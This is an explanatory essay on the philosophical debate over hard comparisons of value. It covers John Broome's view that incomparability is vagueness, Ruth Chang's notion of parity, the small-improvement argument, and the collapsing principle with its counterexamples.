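# John Broome and Ruth Chang on whether incomparability is vagueness

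## What could explain a comparison in which neither option seems better and they are not equal?

In the philosophy of value, a hard comparison is one in which neither option seems better and the two do not seem equally good. John Broome, a moral philosopher at Oxford, holds that such comparisons are vague, meaning that there is no definite answer as to which option is better, much as there may be none as to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law and value at Oxford, holds that in many of them the options are on a par, a fourth relation that people overlook because they recognise only "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". The dispute matters for the theory of choice. As Andersson and Herlitz explain in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), the standard theory counts a choice as rational only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative,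 and in a hard comparison there may be no such option.

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) described a person choosing between two careers, one offering travel and adventure, the other security and a regular income. The secure career would be better for this person if it paid a fortune, and worse if it paid a pittance. Suppose it pays $90,000 and neither career seems better. If the salary rises to $91,000, the secure career improves a little, but it still does not seem better than the adventurous one.

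"Better" here is short for "better as a career for this person". Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out that every comparison of value must be made with respect to some such consideration. Mozart might be more creative than Michelangelo, or better at chess, but he cannot simply be better. The consideration can be just a list, such as pay, interest and time for family, as long as it stays the same across comparisons.

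### The small-improvement argument

The raise of $1,000 is the heart of what Chang named the small-improvement argument. The idea is older than the name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa stated it in 1974 for a person's preferences. Joseph Raz applied it to the value of the options themselves, with a choice between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of conflicting moral requirements. For the two careers it has three premises:

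1. The secure career at $90,000 is neither better nor worse than the adventurous career.
2. The secure career at $91,000 is better than the secure career at $90,000.
3. The secure career at $91,000 is not better than the adventurous career.

Suppose the secure career at $90,000 and the adventurous career are equally good. Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, a principle that Broome counts as part of the logic of comparatives. By premise 2, the secure career at $91,000 would then be better than the adventurous career, which contradicts premise 3. So the two careers are not equally good. By premise 1, neither is better than the other, so none of the three standard relations holds between them.

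If two options are equal, a small improvement to either makes it the better one, just as a pinch of flour added to one of two balanced bags tips the scales. The careers do not behave like that. Someone might reply that they are equal at exactly $90,000 and that the extra $1,000 does make one better. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), answers this kind of reply with the example of a traveller choosing between polar bears in Manitoba and a beach in Florida. She judges neither trip better, and she would have judged the same if the Manitoba trip had cost five Swedish kronor more (about fifty euro cents) when she first heard of it. Nothing marks out one of the two prices as the point of equality, so claiming that the trips are equal at one price leaves the same puzzle at the other.

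### Four explanations

Philosophers have offered four main explanations of hard comparisons, and they differ over the plain statement "the secure career is better".

Donald Regan thinks that hard comparisons are cases of ignorance. On this view, the statement that one career is better than another is either true or false, but the person choosing does not know which. One career is better or the two are exactly equal, however hard it may be to find out. The view still has defenders, such as Forrester (2022), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites. It also cites Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), who argue for complete comparability on different grounds, from the meaning of comparative words.

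Raz holds that "the secure career is better", "the secure career is worse" and "the two are equally good" are all false. He thinks there is no other way for the careers to compare, so they are incomparable.

Chang agrees with Raz that all three statements are false in many such cases, but she denies that incomparability follows. As she uses the word, two things are comparable if some positive relation of value holds between them, meaning one that describes how they stand to each other, such as "better than", and not merely how they don't, such as "not worse than". She imagines a philosopher who recognises only "better" and "worse" and therefore calls any two equally good things incomparable. That philosopher has overlooked equality, and Chang suspects that everyone who recognises only three relations has overlooked a fourth. The analogy shows only that a fourth relation makes sense. To show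 that such a relation sometimes holds in hard comparisons, she adds a "chaining argument", which rests on the idea that a small change in a single respect cannot make comparable things incomparable.

On Broome's view, "better than" is vague and the two careers are a borderline case, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the first career is better than the second.

Raz and Chang therefore accept the conclusion of the small-improvement argument but disagree about what to infer from it. Regan and Broome do not accept it, at least as it stands. Regan must reject one of the premises as mistaken. Broome's response is less obvious and depends on how vague words work.

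### Bald men and break-even salaries

Some men are definitely bald, some are definitely not, and some are borderline cases, neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Counting a borderline man's hairs does not settle whether he is bald, because the problem is with the word "bald", which nobody has defined by a number of hairs.

One acceptable way to make "bald" precise would be a rule that a man is bald if he has fewer than 20,000 hairs, and a rule that put the line at 30,000 might be another. Philosophers call each of these rules a sharpening. According to supervaluation, the theory of vagueness that Kit Fine developed in 1975 and that Broome uses, a vague statement is definitely true if and only if it is true on every acceptable sharpening. If a man has 25,000 hairs, "he is bald" is false on the first rule and true on the second, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false.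 But "he is bald or he is not bald" is true on every sharpening, so it is definitely true even though neither half of it is.

Comparisons can be vague as well, and Elson describes the commonest way in which this happens. Baldness depends on the number of hairs and also on how they are spread. If Hank has fewer hairs than Henry but has them spread over his whole head, who is balder depends on an exchange rate between number and spread, and nobody has fixed that rate. The careers depend in the same way on an exchange rate between money and adventure. A sharpening of "better" fixes the rate exactly, and with it a break-even salary at which the secure career would be precisely as good as the adventurous one. Suppose that the acceptable sharpenings put this salary anywhere between $70,000 and $120,000. Four of them give these results:

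| Break-even salary | Secure career at $90,000 is | Secure career at $91,000 is | Premises that come out false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | better | better | 1 and 3 |
| $90,000 | equally good | better | 3 |
| $90,500 | worse | better | 1 and 3 |
| $100,000 | worse | worse | 1 |

At $90,000 the secure career is better on some sharpenings, worse on others and equally good on one. None of these three statements is true on every sharpening, so none is definitely true. But one of them is true on each sharpening, so "The secure career is better, worse or equally good" is definitely true, just as "He is bald or not bald" is.

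This result assumes that every sharpening ranks the two careers. Broome could not prove this by logic alone, but he argued that at least some sharpenings of a vague comparative must rank everything, and that it is reasonable to think they all do. The result also seems odd to many people because it makes an "either-or" statement true when no part of it is true. Broome accepts this oddity because anyone who adopts supervaluation has already accepted it for "bald or not bald".

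The last column shows that at least one premise of the small-improvement argument is false on every sharpening, so the premises are definitely not all true together. But premise 1 is true on one sharpening and premise 3 is true on many, so neither is definitely false, and it is unsurprising that each looks acceptable on its own.

A defender of vagueness can reply that people find the premises convincing because they interpret them as weaker claims, which are correct. The secure career at $90,000 is *not definitely* better than the adventurous career and not definitely worse. At $91,000 it is still not definitely better. It follows that the careers are not definitely equal, because if they were equal on every sharpening, the raise would make the secure career better on every sharpening. It does not follow that they are definitely unequal. To reach that conclusion, Raz and Chang need the stronger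 premises that the secure career is *definitely not* better at either salary and definitely not worse at $90,000.

Someone who answers "neither" when asked which career is better might mean that it is false that either is better, or only that it is not true. Broome found the same ambiguity in print. Many philosophers, including Broome himself in earlier work, had written that in such cases neither thing is better and the two are not equal. Most of these sentences can be read as "it is not true that" instead of "it is false that". Raz is the exception, since he deliberately ruled out the weaker reading.

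### Coffee, tea and the ignorance view

Someone who thinks ignorance explains these cases can object that very different things are hard to compare, and that people who find a comparison hard should conclude only that they are unsure. Chang replies with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. A person tastes a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee, which is sharp and pungent, and a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, which is warm and soothing. She judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. Chang argues that the taster has authority over the answer because the question is only how the drinks taste to her. Jeff McMahan suggested that the memory of the coffee might fade before she had properly savoured the tea, and Chang replied by changing the example to two dresses hanging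 side by side.

The defender of ignorance can concede the case of the drinks but still say that ignorance explains the case of the careers, because nobody has that sort of authority over which career would be better for her. Chang replies that anyone who concedes the drinks has already accepted that sometimes none of the three standard relations holds. For cases without such authority, she describes an appointments committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members think they have good evidence for this conclusion and do not feel unsure about it. Anyone who thinks they are mistaken has to explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

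Epistemicists, who hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, can give a different answer. They believe that some exact number of hairs divides the bald from everyone else and that nobody can discover it. If they are right, the coffee drinker may know all there is to know about the two tastes and still not know whether "tastes better" applies to them, because she cannot find the boundary of the phrase. Chang's example seems to rely on inspecting the tastes, which would not reveal that boundary. Elson, who sets epistemicism aside, remarks that if hard comparisons are vague and vagueness is ignorance, it is unclear whether the vagueness view and the ignorance view are still rivals. The example does not count against Broome either, because he can take "neither tastes better to me" to mean that neither definitely does.

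### Names for the same cases

Writers often use different words for the same pairs of options. Broome calls them "incommensurate", his critic Erik Carlson writes of "incomparability", and Chang describes many of them as "on a par". Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms, whereas Chang keeps "incommensurable" for things that share no unit of measurement, which may still be ranked. For example, a person can know that she likes oatmeal better than cereal without being able to say by how much. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, called the uses of "incommensurable" "a jumble of loosely related ideas", and Rabinowicz, a philosopher who developed a formal theory of parity, admits that his own use of the word is somewhat arbitrary.

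"Hard comparison" is a neutral term here for the cases to be explained. "Incomparability" means that no positive relation of value holds between two things, and "parity" means Chang's fourth relation. Broome uses different terms in his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's volume. He calls two things incommensurate when neither is definitely better and they are not definitely equally good. The incommensurateness is *hard* if definitely none of the three standard relations holds, and *soft* if it is vague which of them holds. This is a special sense of "hard", so a hard comparison may well be softly incommensurate.

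Incomparability and parity are both kinds of hard incommensurateness, so an argument against hard incommensurateness would count against both Raz and Chang. Broome made such an argument in 1997, based on a claim about comparatives that he named the collapsing principle.

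## How does Broome argue that incomparability is vagueness?

### Stonehenge and the churches

Broome starts from what he calls a standard configuration. It consists of a chain, which is a continuous range of things ordered from best to worst, and a standard, which is a single thing outside the chain that he compares with everything in it. Things at the top of the chain are better than the standard, and the standard is better than things at the bottom. In his first example, he compares churches with Stonehenge for impressiveness. St Peter's in Rome is more impressive than Stonehenge, and Stonehenge is more impressive than a small gospel chapel, but Broome thinks there is no determinate answer for some churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral.

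The two careers fit the same arrangement. The adventurous career is the standard, and versions of the secure career, one at each possible salary, form the chain. Broome asks what is true in the middle of the chain, where neither career seems better.

Broome first sets equality aside. The careers could be equally good at one salary at most, since any raise from there would make the secure career better than the adventurous one and any cut would make it worse. So if there are two or more salaries at which neither career is better, the careers are not equally good at any of them. That leaves two statements, "the secure career is better" and "the adventurous career is better". Raz and Chang take both to be false throughout the middle of the chain, while Broome takes them to be vague there.

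Broome treats the problem as one about comparatives in general, not just comparisons of value, because it arises for other comparisons too. A reddish purple and a reddish orange can be hard to rank for redness, even though redness presumably does not combine several factors that must be weighed.

### A salary of $110,000

If Raz and Chang are right about some range of salaries, it would be natural to add that the range has vague boundaries, since it is hard to believe that a single dollar makes the secure career better. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, describes the result as a chain with five zones. The figures below are invented to illustrate this chain, and they replace the earlier range of break-even salaries.

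| Salary of the secure career | "The secure career is better" | "The adventurous career is better" |
|---|---|---|
| Above $120,000 | definitely true | definitely false |
| $100,000 to $120,000 | vague | definitely false |
| $75,000 to $100,000 | definitely false | definitely false |
| $60,000 to $75,000 | definitely false | vague |
| Below $60,000 | definitely false | definitely true |

The picture looks reasonable, but Broome argues that it is inconsistent. At $110,000 the adventurous career is definitely not better. It was definitely not better when the secure career paid $90,000, and more pay only helps the secure career. Yet it is vague whether the secure career is better. Broome now applies what he calls the special version of the collapsing principle:

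*If y is definitely not more F than x, and x is not definitely not more F than y, then x is definitely more F than y.*

Here F can be any adjective that has a comparative, such as "good" or "red". The phrase "not definitely not" means that x is either definitely more F than y or a borderline case of being more F than y. If x is the secure career at $110,000 and y is the adventurous career, both conditions hold, so the secure career is definitely better. But according to the table, it is vague at $110,000 whether the secure career is better, which is a contradiction.

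The same reasoning applies to every salary between $100,000 and $120,000. A mirror-image argument implies that the adventurous career is definitely better at $65,000. So neither vague zone can exist alongside the middle zone.

This shows that hard incommensurateness would need perfectly sharp borders, but not yet that it is impossible. At some exact salary, one more cent would turn the secure career from definitely not better into definitely better, and at some lower salary, one cent less would make it definitely worse.

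The argument counts against parity as much as against incomparability, because it assumes only that in the middle zone each career is definitely not better than the other. Constantinescu points out that defenders of either view accept this. Suppose that the careers are on a par at $90,000, and that at $110,000 it is vague whether the secure career is better than the adventurous one or only on a par with it. The adventurous career is not better in either case, so the collapsing principle applies again. Anyone who accepts the principle and believes in parity must therefore say that parity starts and stops at exact salaries.

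### Why believe the collapsing principle?

Broome says he has only one real argument for the principle. If y is definitely not more F than x, but it is not ruled out that x is more F than y, then x has a clear advantage over y with respect to F. The slightest advantage is enough to make x more F than y, just as one object is heavier than another if the scales tip towards it at all.

He supports this with a thought experiment. Canberra's suburbs are named after great Australians, and each new suburb must be named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Two candidates remain, Exe and Wye. The person deciding concludes that Wye is definitely not greater than Exe, but that it is not definite that Exe is not greater than Wye. If the two were equally great, it would be unclear who should get the suburb, and tossing a coin might be right. It would also be unclear if they were not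 equal but definitely neither was greater. In this case, though, Broome thinks nobody need hesitate, and choosing Wye would be quite wrong. Since the suburb must go to the greater Australian, he concludes that Exe must be greater. The conclusion also holds when there is no suburb to name, because that cannot affect who is greater.

The example makes a good case for giving the suburb to Exe, but a weaker one for concluding that Exe must be greater. Exe may deserve the suburb and Wye certainly does not, which seems reason enough to choose Exe even if it is vague whether Exe is greater. Critics have also constructed counterexamples to the principle, and Broome accepted in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022) that it is not true in every case.

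### Why not accept sharp borders?

Raz and Chang could keep the collapsing principle if they accepted sharp borders. Broome admits that such borders are not obviously absurd, because some comparisons have them. If the standard were itself a secure career paying $90,000, the border would lie at exactly $90,000. But when the standard is of a different kind, he knows of no way to find the border and nobody who could. He does not believe that "redder than this purple patch" has a border that nobody can detect, and he thinks the same of "better than".

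An epistemicist, who believes in undetectable borders, would reject this step, and Broome acknowledged the gap. He called his paper "handicapped" because he wrote it before Timothy Williamson published *Vagueness*, the best-known defence of epistemicism.

Broome also looked for comparatives that have hard incommensurateness and found no convincing ones. He invented the word "mucheavier" to mean "more than a kilogram heavier". If two objects differ by half a kilogram, neither is mucheavier than the other, and the border at one kilogram is sharp. But the only property involved is weight, so Broome regards "mucheavier than" as a fragment of "heavier than", not as the comparative of a separate property, "mucheaviness". These failures made him suspicious of hard incommensurateness in general, though he did not claim that nobody could construct a case.

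A more serious candidate is the Pareto relation from economics. One arrangement of society is Pareto-better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This relation leaves many pairs unranked, and its borders are sharp, at least if it is clear what is good for each person. If nobody could weigh one person's good against another's, "better" might just mean "Pareto-better". Broome argues that we sometimes can. He imagines a piece of good fortune that could go either to someone who already has all she can use and would hardly benefit, or to someone who would escape from grinding poverty. Anyone who believes in goodness at all must agree that it would be better for the second person to have it. But if we can sometimes weigh one person's good against another's, there will be borderline cases in which it is unclear how to weigh them, and "better" will be vague.

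Amartya Sen's work on social choice seems to support sharp borders too. Sen allows a range of weights for each person's good and ranks one option above another if it comes out higher on every combination of weights. Broome replies that this fits his own view, because each combination of weights acts as a sharpening of "better". Sen says that an option is better if it passes this test, but he does not say that "better" is false of every option that fails it. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, similarly think that Sen's account of economic inequality needs only a small change to agree with supervaluation.

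### What remains is soft incommensurateness

If hard incommensurateness needs sharp borders, and "better" does not have them, then there is no zone in which it is definitely false that the adventurous career is better and also definitely false that the secure one is. The whole middle of the chain, from $60,000 to $120,000, is vague. The only reason for saying that the adventurous career was definitely not better at $110,000 was that it was definitely not better at lower salaries in the hard zone. Without that zone, it is vague at $110,000 whether the adventurous career is better, just as it is vague whether the secure one is.

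If it is vague whether the adventurous career is better than the secure one, it must also be vague whether the secure career is better than the adventurous one. If the secure career were definitely better, the adventurous career would definitely not be better, since two things cannot each be better than the other. If the secure career were definitely not better, then by the collapsing principle the adventurous career would definitely be better. Either way, it would not be vague whether the adventurous career is better. Erik Carlson later named this consequence of the collapsing principle vagueness symmetry. Constantinescu notes that the two are equivalent, so a counterexample to one is a counterexample to the other.

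Because of vagueness symmetry, Broome also thinks that at least some sharpenings of "better" rank everything. Suppose every sharpening left a gap of at least $5,000 between the highest salary at which the secure career is worse and the lowest at which it is better. The top of the gap is never above $120,000, so the bottom would never be above $115,000. At $117,000, "the adventurous career is better" would then be false on every sharpening, and so definitely false. But $117,000 lies in the soft zone, where this statement is vague. Broome sets aside as uninteresting the possibility of a series of sharpenings whose gaps shrink towards nothing. A few sharpenings could still have gaps, but he doubts that any do, because he has found no clear case of hard incommensurateness anywhere else.

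### The general version and its cost

The special version of the principle covers only cases in which one of the two statements is definitely false. In the soft zone neither is, so Broome adds a general version:

*If it is more true that x is more F than y than that y is more F than x, then x is more F than y.*

Broome uses "more true" loosely, to cover any way one statement might rate higher than another in truth. A true statement is more true than a vague one, and a vague one is more true than a false one. The principle applies only to a comparison and its reverse. Broome does not think every statement that is more true than its negation is true, and he remarks that someone who is more dead than alive is not necessarily dead. *Hypercomparatives* (Morton 1997), which Broome read in typescript, contains a corresponding condition: if x exceeds y by more than y exceeds x, then x exceeds y.

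The general version has an unwelcome consequence. As the salary falls below $120,000, the top border of the vague zone, "the secure career is better" must drop abruptly from true to something well short of true, although one would expect it to fade gradually to false. Suppose it were still nearly true just below $120,000, and "the adventurous career is better" were nearly false. The first statement would then be more true than the second, so by the general version the secure career would be better and the salary would lie outside the vague zone. For the same reason, the first statement cannot be nearly true anywhere in the zone.

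Broome admits that this is paradoxical, since his view also has a sharp boundary where there seems to be none. He accepts it as "the lesser of two evils". Under soft incommensurateness the statement drops only from true to not true, which is a smaller jump than the drop from true to false under hard incommensurateness, but nobody can detect where it happens either. His objection to undetectable borders therefore applies to his own view, so he can only compare two awkward positions, not refute one of them.

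### The argument from gradation

Broome's second argument does not depend on the collapsing principle. It starts from the thought that moving up the chain should make a steady difference. At both $62,000 and $118,000, it is vague whether the secure career is better, but the claim that it is better seems much closer to the truth at $118,000.

If degrees of truth were numbers between 0 and 1, this thought would conflict with the general version of the principle. As the salary rose, the number for "the secure career is better" would increase and the number for "the adventurous career is better" would decrease. One number would be higher than the other except at a salary where they were equal, and the principle would make the statement with the higher number definitely true. Piggins and Salles conclude that anyone who accepts the general version must give up numerical degrees of truth.

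Broome accepts Morton's suggestion that some degrees of truth cannot be ranked against each other. One statement can then become steadily truer while the other becomes steadily less true, without either ever being truer than the other. Similarly, the secure career can improve without becoming definitely better than the adventurous one.

To show how vagueness could produce such degrees, Broome proposed a principle that he called greatervaluation:

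*One statement is truer than another if it is true on every sharpening that makes the other true, and also on some sharpening that does not.*

Suppose the break-even salaries now run from $60,000 to $120,000. "The secure career is better at $80,000" is true on the sharpenings that put the break-even salary below $80,000. "The secure career is better at $100,000" is true on all of those and also on the sharpenings that put the break-even salary between $80,000 and $100,000, so the second statement is truer. In general, each raise makes it truer that the secure career is better. Even the $1,000 raise in the small-improvement argument does this, although it does not settle the comparison.

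Greatervaluation does not rank a comparison against its reverse. At $110,000, the secure career is better on sharpenings with a break-even salary below $110,000, and the adventurous career is better on those with a break-even salary above it. No sharpening makes both statements true, so neither is true on every sharpening where the other is. Calling the first statement truer because more sharpenings support it would bring back numerical degrees, and the general version would then collapse the vague zone.

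In 1997 Broome used gradation mainly to describe soft incommensurateness. In 2022 he made it a separate reason for doubting hard incommensurateness. If there were a hard zone from $75,000 to $100,000, it would be equally definite at $76,000 and at $99,000 that the secure career was not better than the adventurous one. The secure career would be better at $99,000 than at $76,000, but its standing relative to the adventurous career would apparently be the same. As the salary rose, that standing would improve through the lower vague zone, stay the same across the $25,000 hard zone, and then improve again.

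By then Broome had withdrawn his claim that greatervaluation is true in general, because Henrik Andersson and Chang had persuaded him that many properties have degrees that do not come from vagueness. For example, some definitely red colours are redder than others, and the vagueness of "red" cannot explain this because all these colours are red on every sharpening. Such degrees can sometimes override the degrees that come from greatervaluation. Broome now uses the principle only to show how vagueness can give rise to degrees.

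He also calls the evidence from gradation "inconclusive", since a defender of hard incommensurateness might find another source of degrees. For instance, she could say that the secure career is closer to being better at $99,000 than at $76,000 because it would need a smaller raise to become better. Broome replies that such an account needs extra assumptions, whereas vagueness provides the degrees by itself. He went on to use gradation in another argument, about people who face a sequence of hard choices.

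## Is the collapsing principle true?

Broome claimed that the collapsing principle holds for every comparative, so a single counterexample would refute it. His critics have proposed several, most of which have little to do with hard choices.

### Much heavier

In *Making Comparisons Count* (2002), Chang used the relation "much heavier than" to argue against the principle. Suppose one suitcase weighs 20 kilograms and another weighs 26, and it is a borderline case whether the second is much heavier than the first. The first is definitely not much heavier than the second. By the collapsing principle, the second would then definitely be much heavier than the first, so the case would not be borderline. The relation also has the five zones that Broome considers impossible. If two suitcases weigh nearly the same, it is definitely false that either is much heavier, and this middle zone has vague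 borders on both sides.

Broome can dismiss this relation, like his own "mucheavier than", as a fragment of "heavier than". Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, reaches the same conclusion from grammar. English comparatives accept modifiers such as "somewhat", so Smith can be somewhat heavier than Jones but not "somewhat much heavier". "Much" modifies a comparative and is not part of one. "Better than" passes this test, since one career can be somewhat better than another.

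Gustafsson argues that the distinction matters for logic, though it could look like an excuse for ignoring an awkward case. For example, "more F than" is plausibly transitive, while "a little bit more F than" clearly is not. That example does not help much here, because "much heavier than" is transitive too. A better reason for the distinction is that a comparative holds whenever one thing has even slightly more of the property, whereas "much heavier than" requires a large difference.

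### Features that may not count

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, argued against the collapsing principle through vagueness symmetry, the claim that if it is vague whether x is better than y, it is also vague whether y is better than x. Broome had already derived symmetry from the principle, using the fact that two things cannot each be better than the other. The principle can also be derived from symmetry, so the two are equivalent.

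The principle follows from symmetry. Suppose that y is definitely not better than x, but that it is not definite that x is not better than y. Then either x is definitely better than y or it is vague whether x is better. If it were vague, then by symmetry it would also be vague whether y is better than x, which contradicts the first supposition. So x is definitely better than y, as the principle requires.

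The principle therefore excludes only what Elson calls "one-sided" cases, in which it is vague whether x is better than y, but y is definitely not better than x. Carlson thinks such cases are common. In one of his examples, Alf and Beth are equally good at everything that clearly matters in a philosopher, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, though it certainly does not make anyone a worse one. If it is indeterminate, then it is vague whether Alf is better than Beth, but Beth is definitely not better than Alf. Carlson's other example is two alarm clocks that differ only in that one is waterproof. Alarm clocks rarely get wet, so it may be indeterminate whether being waterproof makes the clock better.

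Broome acknowledged this as a strong objection in 2004 but rejected it in 2009. He replied that he saw no reason to believe in this sort of indefiniteness, and that Carlson's example "does not demonstrate there is; it assumes it" (quoted in Elson 2014, *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*).

This reply fits badly with Broome's own account of the two careers. If nobody has fixed the exact weight of adventure against money, it is hard to see why whether rhetorical skill has any weight must be settled. Suppose the acceptable weights for rhetorical skill run from zero to some small positive number. Alf is then equal to Beth on the sharpening that gives the skill no weight and better on all the others, which is the case Carlson describes. Broome would have to explain why the range can never include zero.

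Andersson (2015), in *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle*, still considers Broome's reply the most promising defence. But he concludes that the debate will end in stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for the principle itself.

Constantinescu accepts that features of doubtful relevance are probably everywhere, but applies the principle only to predicates whose criteria are definite. In the usual hard comparison, it is clear which considerations count, and only their ranking is vague. With Alf and Beth, the vagueness comes from the concept of a good philosopher, which has no definite criteria.

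Carlson had foreseen this move and objected that it would be ad hoc and would make Broome's argument much less interesting. "Better as a career", for instance, probably has no definite list of criteria. Constantinescu replies that the restriction is not ad hoc, because only vagueness about ranking is peculiar to comparisons, and the principle was always about comparisons. He also points out that each way of fixing the criteria produces an ordinary chain and standard. This seems to answer Carlson's second objection too. If two careers were definitely incommensurate in the hard sense, they would have to be so on every way of fixing the criteria, and Broome's argument could be run on any one of them. In *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle*, Carlson (2013) maintains that Constantinescu's defence fails and adds further arguments against the principle.

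### The balding cavalier

Gustafsson constructed a case that avoids Broome's reply, since there is no doubt about which features count. Two prospective cavaliers are alike in every relevant respect, except that one definitely has a full head of hair and the other is borderline bald. For superficial reasons, baldness definitely makes a man a worse cavalier. The balding man is definitely not the better cavalier, but it is vague whether the other man is better, because it is vague whether the balding man is bald.

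A defender of the principle might say that there is a definite difference between the two men, because the borderline man must at least be balder. Carlson formulated the assumption behind this defence and named it the monadic collapsing principle:

*If y is definitely not F, and x is not definitely not F, then x is definitely more F than y.*

He then rejected it by changing the example. Suppose one cavalier is definitely bald and the other is a borderline case. Suppose also that, given their other qualities, each is a good cavalier if and only if he is not bald. Then the bald man is definitely not good, and the other is a borderline case of being good. By the monadic principle, the borderline man is definitely better. But he could be better only by not being bald, and it is vague whether he is bald.

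Andersson defends the monadic principle with a similar example of two philosophers, one definitely narrow-minded and the other a borderline case. He argues that the first must be more narrow-minded, so there is a definite difference between them. Gustafsson objects that this inference relies on the principle in dispute.

Critics can also grant that the balding man is balder, provided they add that only whether a cavalier is bald matters, not how bald he is. Elson's counterexample already includes this assumption.

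### Ireland, France and China

Elson describes himself as a "country size snob". When he chooses a holiday, he prefers large countries to countries that are not large, but within each group size makes no difference to him. Russia is far bigger than the United States, and that gives him no reason to prefer it. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Suppose the three are equally good destinations in every other respect. There are then two kinds of sharpening:

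| France counts as | Ireland compared with France | France compared with China |
|---|---|---|
| large | France is better | equally good |
| not large | equally good | China is better |

Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is vague whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then makes France definitely better. Only being large could make France better, so France must definitely be large. France is definitely not better than China, but it is not definite that China is no better than France. By the same principle, China is definitely better, so France must definitely not be large. This is a contradiction, and the only assumption about France was that it is a borderline case.

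Elson concludes that the collapsing principle is either false or empty. The principle leads to contradictions if there can be borderline cases. If there can't be any, it has nothing to apply to, and incommensurateness cannot be vagueness either.

Broome's version of the example differs slightly from Elson's, but the argument works with either. For Broome, largeness is the only thing that makes a destination good, so a country is definitely good if and only if it is definitely large. For Elson, largeness is one consideration among several, and it decides the matter only because the countries are equal in all other respects.

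Elson's paper opens with a more artificial example, the relation "settaller than", which holds between two sets if the first contains more tall men. Gustafsson objects that this is not a comparative, because there is no adjective "settall". He accepts that "better as a holiday destination" is a comparative but questions the step from "France is better than Ireland" to "France is large". Perhaps a borderline large country is better than one that is definitely not large, and a definitely large country is better than a borderline one. France would then be better than Ireland and worse than China, without contradiction. Elson could stipulate that his preferences do not work like this, but Gustafsson would then doubt that the example is plausible.

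Broome rejects this defence of his own principle. He agrees that the step is not valid in general, since Andorra is definitely larger than Monaco but not definitely large. But it is valid here under supervaluation. If France is a borderline case, it is not large on at least one sharpening. As the table shows, France and Ireland are equally good on that sharpening, so France is not better than Ireland on every sharpening and therefore not definitely better. Elson had used the same reasoning about sets of men. Someone with a different theory of vagueness could still agree with Gustafsson, but Broome relies on supervaluation throughout.

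It is less clear how widely the principle fails. Broome calls Elson's property "highly contrived", because on every sharpening all the countries that are not large are exactly equal, and he knows of no more natural property like it. Elson, however, offered the countries because they were more natural than the sets, and he doubts that the principle can be restricted to avoid such cases. But he describes one case, suggested by Broome, that produces no contradiction. Two navies have ten warships each, and one of them also has three borderline warships. By the principle, that navy definitely has more warships. This could be true even if none of the three is definitely a warship, as long as every sharpening counts at least one of them.

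Elson replies that he can turn almost any borderline case into a contradiction. He takes one set with two clear cases, a second with one clear case and one borderline case, and a third with a single clear case, and asks which contains more. But this method compares sets by counting their members, as "settaller" does, so Gustafsson's grammatical objection applies to it too.

### A weaker principle

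Carlson pointed out in 2013 that a weaker principle survives Elson's example:

*If y is definitely not more F than x, and x is not definitely not more F than y, then x is definitely either more F than y or equally F.*

France is better than Ireland on one kind of sharpening and equally good on the other, so it is definitely either better or equally good. The same is true of Alf and Beth, of the clocks, and of the cavaliers.

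The weaker principle still rules out hard incommensurateness with vague borders. In the earlier chain of careers, when the secure career paid between $100,000 and $120,000, it was vague whether it was better than the adventurous one, but definite that the adventurous one was not better. By the weaker principle, the secure career at $105,000 is definitely at least as good as the adventurous career. The secure career is definitely better at $110,000 than at $105,000, so at $110,000 it is definitely better than the adventurous career too. This contradicts the assumption that at $110,000 it is vague whether the secure career is better. The argument does not apply to Elson's countries, because a slightly larger country is not definitely a better destination.

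In *A more plausible collapsing principle*, Herlitz and Andersson (2018) argue that the weaker principle is at least as intuitive as the original. Broome and Carlson see no independent reason to believe it. Broome's case for the original was that the slightest advantage is enough to make one thing more F than another. If Elson is right, something can have such an advantage without being definitely more F, because it may be only equally F. Raz and Chang can then ask why it may not be incommensurate instead. They could accept a principle that ended with "more F, equally F or incommensurate", but it would no longer count against them. Herlitz and Andersson's version leaves out incommensurability, which is the possibility in dispute, so it needs its own argument.

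### What Broome gave up

By 2022 Broome accepted that the collapsing principle is "not universally true". He considers Elson's counterexample sound, and those of Carlson and Gustafsson less conclusive but still effective. He calls the principle "subject to severe doubt". But he still finds it attractive, thinks it may well be true in common cases, and counts it as some evidence against hard incommensurateness.

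Where the collapsing principle holds, it implies what Broome calls matching vagueness, which means that it is vague whether the secure career is better at exactly the salaries where it is vague whether the adventurous career is better. Without the principle, the two ranges might only overlap. For example, it might be vague whether the secure career is better from $70,000 to $120,000, and whether the adventurous career is better from $60,000 to $110,000. At $115,000 the vagueness would be one-sided, because it would be vague whether the secure career is better but definitely false that the adventurous career is. But at no salary would both statements be definitely false, so a defender of vagueness can give up the collapsing principle and still deny hard incommensurateness.

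At $115,000 the adventurous career is then worse or unranked on almost every sharpening. The drawback is that some sharpenings must leave the two careers unranked, so "The secure career is better, worse or equally good" would no longer be definitely true.

The counterexamples also aren't cases of hard incommensurateness. Alf is either better than Beth or equal to her, and France is either better than Ireland or equal to it. Broome adds that the only countries definitely neither better nor worse than France are those of exactly the same size, and they are equally good. Refuting the principle removes an obstacle for Raz and Chang, but they still have to show that all three standard relations sometimes definitely fail.

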